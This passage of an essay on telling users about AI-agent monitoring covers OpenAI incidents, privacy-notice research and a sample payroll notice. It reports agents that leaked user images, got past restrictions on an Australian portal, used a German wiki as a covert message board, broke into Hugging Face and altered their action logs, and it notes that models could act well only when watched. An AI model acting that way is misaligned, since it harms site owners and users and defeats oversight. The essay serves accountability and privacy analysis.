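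OpenAI didn't notify the people whose images had leaked. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), the company said its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from relinking the images to their owners. It had removed names, contact details and metadata before using them. By contrast, when a breach at Mixpanel, an outside analytics company, exposed data about OpenAI's users, OpenAI said it was notifying the affected users and organizations.

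So the measure that protected users from OpenAI's researchers also prevented OpenAI from warning them. Under the GDPR, a company generally doesn't have to re-identify people just to meet its duties to them. If contacting people after a high-risk breach would take disproportionate effort, the company may make a public announcement instead, but it must inform them just as effectively.

OpenAI's announcement would probably not meet that standard if it applied. The company declined to say whether the images showed real people and didn't disclose when the agents had posted them, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the 53 cases meant 53 images or 53 users who might each have uploaded several. A person who had given ChatGPT a family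 photo couldn't tell whether it was one of the images posted.

OpenAI might reply that data-protection law no longer covered the images because they were anonymous. Whether they were anonymous depends on what they showed, since a face can identify someone even after the photo's metadata is removed.

Providers could warn people without giving up this protection. OpenAI could publish digital fingerprints of the leaked images and let users check their own pictures against them on their own devices. A provider could also attach a random code to each session it keeps for research and store the list linking codes to accounts in a separate system. A researcher who found a leaked salary file could send a message through that system without learning who received it. The sessions would then be pseudonymous rather than anonymous, so the GDPR would still apply to them, but the provider could reach the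 accountant.

Business data was not part of this incident unless an administrator had opted in to training. But Conrad Stosz of the research organization Transluce told Mills that a customer's own agent, if it has access to sensitive information, could plausibly reveal some of it while carrying out a business user's instruction.

### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organizations

By September 26, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 outside organizations about unauthorized or unexpected activity by its agents. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that this activity occurred during training and evaluation, and that governments, universities and public agencies ran some of the websites involved. The organizations notified were not customers whose sessions a monitor had flagged.

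OpenAI sends a notice when a model may have bypassed security controls, made an online service less available, or otherwise harmed someone's website or service. According to TechSpot, it also sends one when it can't establish whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't prove that anyone was hacked. If an uncertain warning is worth sending to a university, one about a payroll test seems worth sending to the accountant too.

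Finding out afterward whom to warn is expensive. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which cost more than $500,000 a day. AI systems filtered the possible cases before human investigators looked at them.

The warnings could also come late. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but the Australian authorities didn't hear about it until September. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI also stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board.

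OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the wiki activity because the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and covered it in publications such as system cards. It treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, started working with Hugging Face immediately and disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

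So how quickly people heard about a problem depended heavily on how OpenAI classified it, and that classification is a poor guide to who needs a warning. Calling the damage to a wiki a research question doesn't help the person who has to clean it up. A rigged payroll test isn't a security incident either, but the accountant needs to know about it before payday, not when the next system card appears.

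OpenAI has since tried to make public disclosure more regular. On September 16, it published six reports of misbehavior along with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag a possible case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no timetable for complex cases, including those that may require notifying outsiders.

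As a result, the cases most likely to have harmed someone have no deadline. OpenAI can fairly say that such investigations take time, and that a hasty public report could expose a weakness someone hasn't fixed. But it could still send the person affected a short private warning and explain fully later.

### Who reads a standing notice?

Most sessions are never flagged, so few users receive a warning that is sent after a flag. The rest depend on a standing notice, such as a privacy policy, which very few people read.

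Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. About 74 percent used a quick sign-up option that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, although reading it properly would have taken about half an hour. The researchers had also planted clauses in the terms of service, including one under which users gave up their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent of participants missed them.

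The students knew they were in a study, but shoppers behave much the same way. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read little of it.

When a privacy notice appears may matter more than how well it is written. In *The Impact of Timing on the Salience of Smartphone App Privacy Notices*, Balebako and colleagues (2015) had people install and play a history quiz app, then tested what they remembered of its privacy notice. People who saw the notice while using the app remembered it significantly better than people who saw it in the app store. For an agent, the equivalent moment is when a user shares sensitive data, such as when an accountant attaches a salary file. One sentence about monitoring at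 that point would probably inform users better than a new paragraph in the privacy policy.

The long policy is still worth correcting. Regulators, journalists and employers' lawyers read such documents and can act for the many people who don't. A policy also records what the provider has promised, so someone can later compare it with what the provider did.

### What chatbot users expect

Many users already suspect that their chats aren't private. In Tran and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT users, participants on average doubted that their conversations would stay private, and 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. More than a third had still discussed their personal finances with ChatGPT.

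Users can be generally suspicious and still not know the rules, though. Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health*. Some participants wrongly believed that the laws protecting what they told a therapist also protected what they told a chatbot. The sample was small and the subject unusually private, so the study can't show how common this mistake is. But it suggests that when a notice leaves something out, people may assume that the rules of a familiar relationship apply.

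An accountant might make a similar mistake by assuming that an AI provider has the same professional duty as an outside auditor to keep the salary file confidential. Neither study tested what people expect about monitoring for the model's own misbehavior. An accurate description of this monitoring may reassure users who expect human reviewers everywhere and alarm those who expect nobody to look.

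### Does knowing about monitoring put people off?

Knowing about surveillance can change what people look up. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the comparison, and the longer-term trend also turned downward.

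This is decent evidence that people avoid legal but suspicious-looking activity when they think the government may be watching, though Penney compared periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so other events could explain part of the fall. The finding doesn't apply directly to agents, because the readers had reason to fear being taken for terrorists, whereas a monitor that checks for cheating by an agent doesn't put the accountant under suspicion.

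Whether a person or a program reads the sessions probably matters too. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that a person controlled it and others that it was automated. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to do so.

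A vague notice such as "we may review your sessions" may therefore put people off more than an exact one. The accountant might imagine a stranger reading the salary file when, in most cases, only software does. An exact notice might still make some people more cautious. That would be good if the accountant replaced the employees' names with staff numbers before attaching the file, but bad if the accountant held back details that the agent needed for the repair.

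If users aren't told about the monitor, they could still become more cautious later, when they find out about it. An accountant who discovers the monitor when it stops a session may become more cautious than one who knew about it from the start.

### Would a notice help the model hide?

A provider might object that telling users about the monitor would make it less effective. Models learn from text on the web, so a help page describing the monitor may end up in a later model's training data. That model might then behave well only when it expects to be monitored.

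But leaving the monitor out of a privacy policy would keep the accountant from learning about it without hiding much from the model, because the existence and purpose of these monitors are already public. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes all four layers of OpenAI's system. Agents have also already tried to hide what they did. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that about 20 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had tried to alter the logs of their actions.

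A provider can still reasonably keep the details of detection secret, including the instructions it gives the reviewing model, the scores that trigger a flag and the signals it trusts most. None of these would help the accountant decide whether to upload a salary file. Tax authorities similarly announce that they audit returns but don't publish the formula they use to select them.

Whether to disclose which sessions are monitored is harder to decide. An accountant needs to know if no monitor is checking the agent, but an attacker could use a list of unmonitored routes to avoid detection. OpenAI has disclosed the main gap in its coverage, the Chat Completions interface, where its other safety checks still apply. That seems right, because customers who wrongly believe a monitor is running may skip their own checks.

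Explaining an individual flag can reveal more than a standing notice, because someone could collect many explanations and work out what triggers the monitor. The provider can limit this by describing what the agent did, which the accountant could find in the files anyway, and leaving out which signal triggered the flag.

Telling users about the monitoring may also improve it. Arora argues that a monitor "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organizations never specify what their agents may do. An accountant who knows that software compares the agent's work with the instructions has a reason to write "Do not change the test", and that instruction would give the monitor a clear rule to check.

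### A notice for the payroll agent

Suppose the accountant in Dublin uses an agent that the employer buys from an invented provider, Example AI. The left column of the table is a complete notice of about 130 words, in which "we" means the employer. The retention periods and promises are also invented, and a real employer would have to replace them with what it and its provider do.

| Wording of the notice | What it answers | Who must deliver it |
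|---|---|---|
| When you use the payroll agent, Example AI's software reads your messages, every file the agent opens, and the agent's reasoning and actions. | What does the software scan? | The employer, using a description that Example AI must supply |
| It checks whether the agent did what you asked. It also checks for illegal use. Example AI doesn't use your sessions for research or training. | Why? | The employer; Example AI would owe its own notice if it did research for itself |
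| If it flags the agent's work, we will tell you. Our security team may read the flagged part. Example AI's staff may not, unless the law requires it. | Who may read it? | The employer, after getting Example AI's commitment in the contract |
| Example AI deletes sessions after 30 days. We delete flagged parts after 90. | How long do they keep it? | The employer, with Example AI confirming its own period |
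| We won't use mistakes we find this way to rate or discipline you, but we may act on serious wrongdoing such as fraud. | Can the findings count against me? | The employer, since Example AI can't make this promise for it |
| To object, or to see and correct a finding, contact our data protection officer. You can also complain to the data-protection authority. | How do I object? | The employer; Example AI too, for any use it decides on itself |

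The employer should show this notice before the first session, on the screen where the accountant attaches files, and link to a full notice with the legal basis and the other details that European law requires. It should show the notice again if the purposes change. An acknowledgment button could record that the accountant saw the notice, but it shouldn't be labeled "I consent", because the employer isn't relying on consent.

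Providers are most likely to resist the sentence ruling out research and training. A provider that studies sessions would have to replace it with something like, "Example AI also studies flagged sessions, with names removed, to learn why agents make mistakes." It would then need to give the accountant a way to decline and a separate notice explaining the research.

With a personal subscription, the provider must give the whole notice itself. The sentence about discipline would become a promise about the account, such as "A mistake by the agent won't count against your account." If the accountant uses a payroll company's app, the app should name the AI provider before the accountant types anything. The payroll company controls that screen, so the provider should supply the wording and require the company to display it.

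The 200 employees in the salary file won't see any of these screens. Their employer can email them: "Payroll staff use an AI agent that may open your salary record. Software run by Example AI reads the same record to check the agent's work." The email should link to the full notice and name someone who can answer questions.
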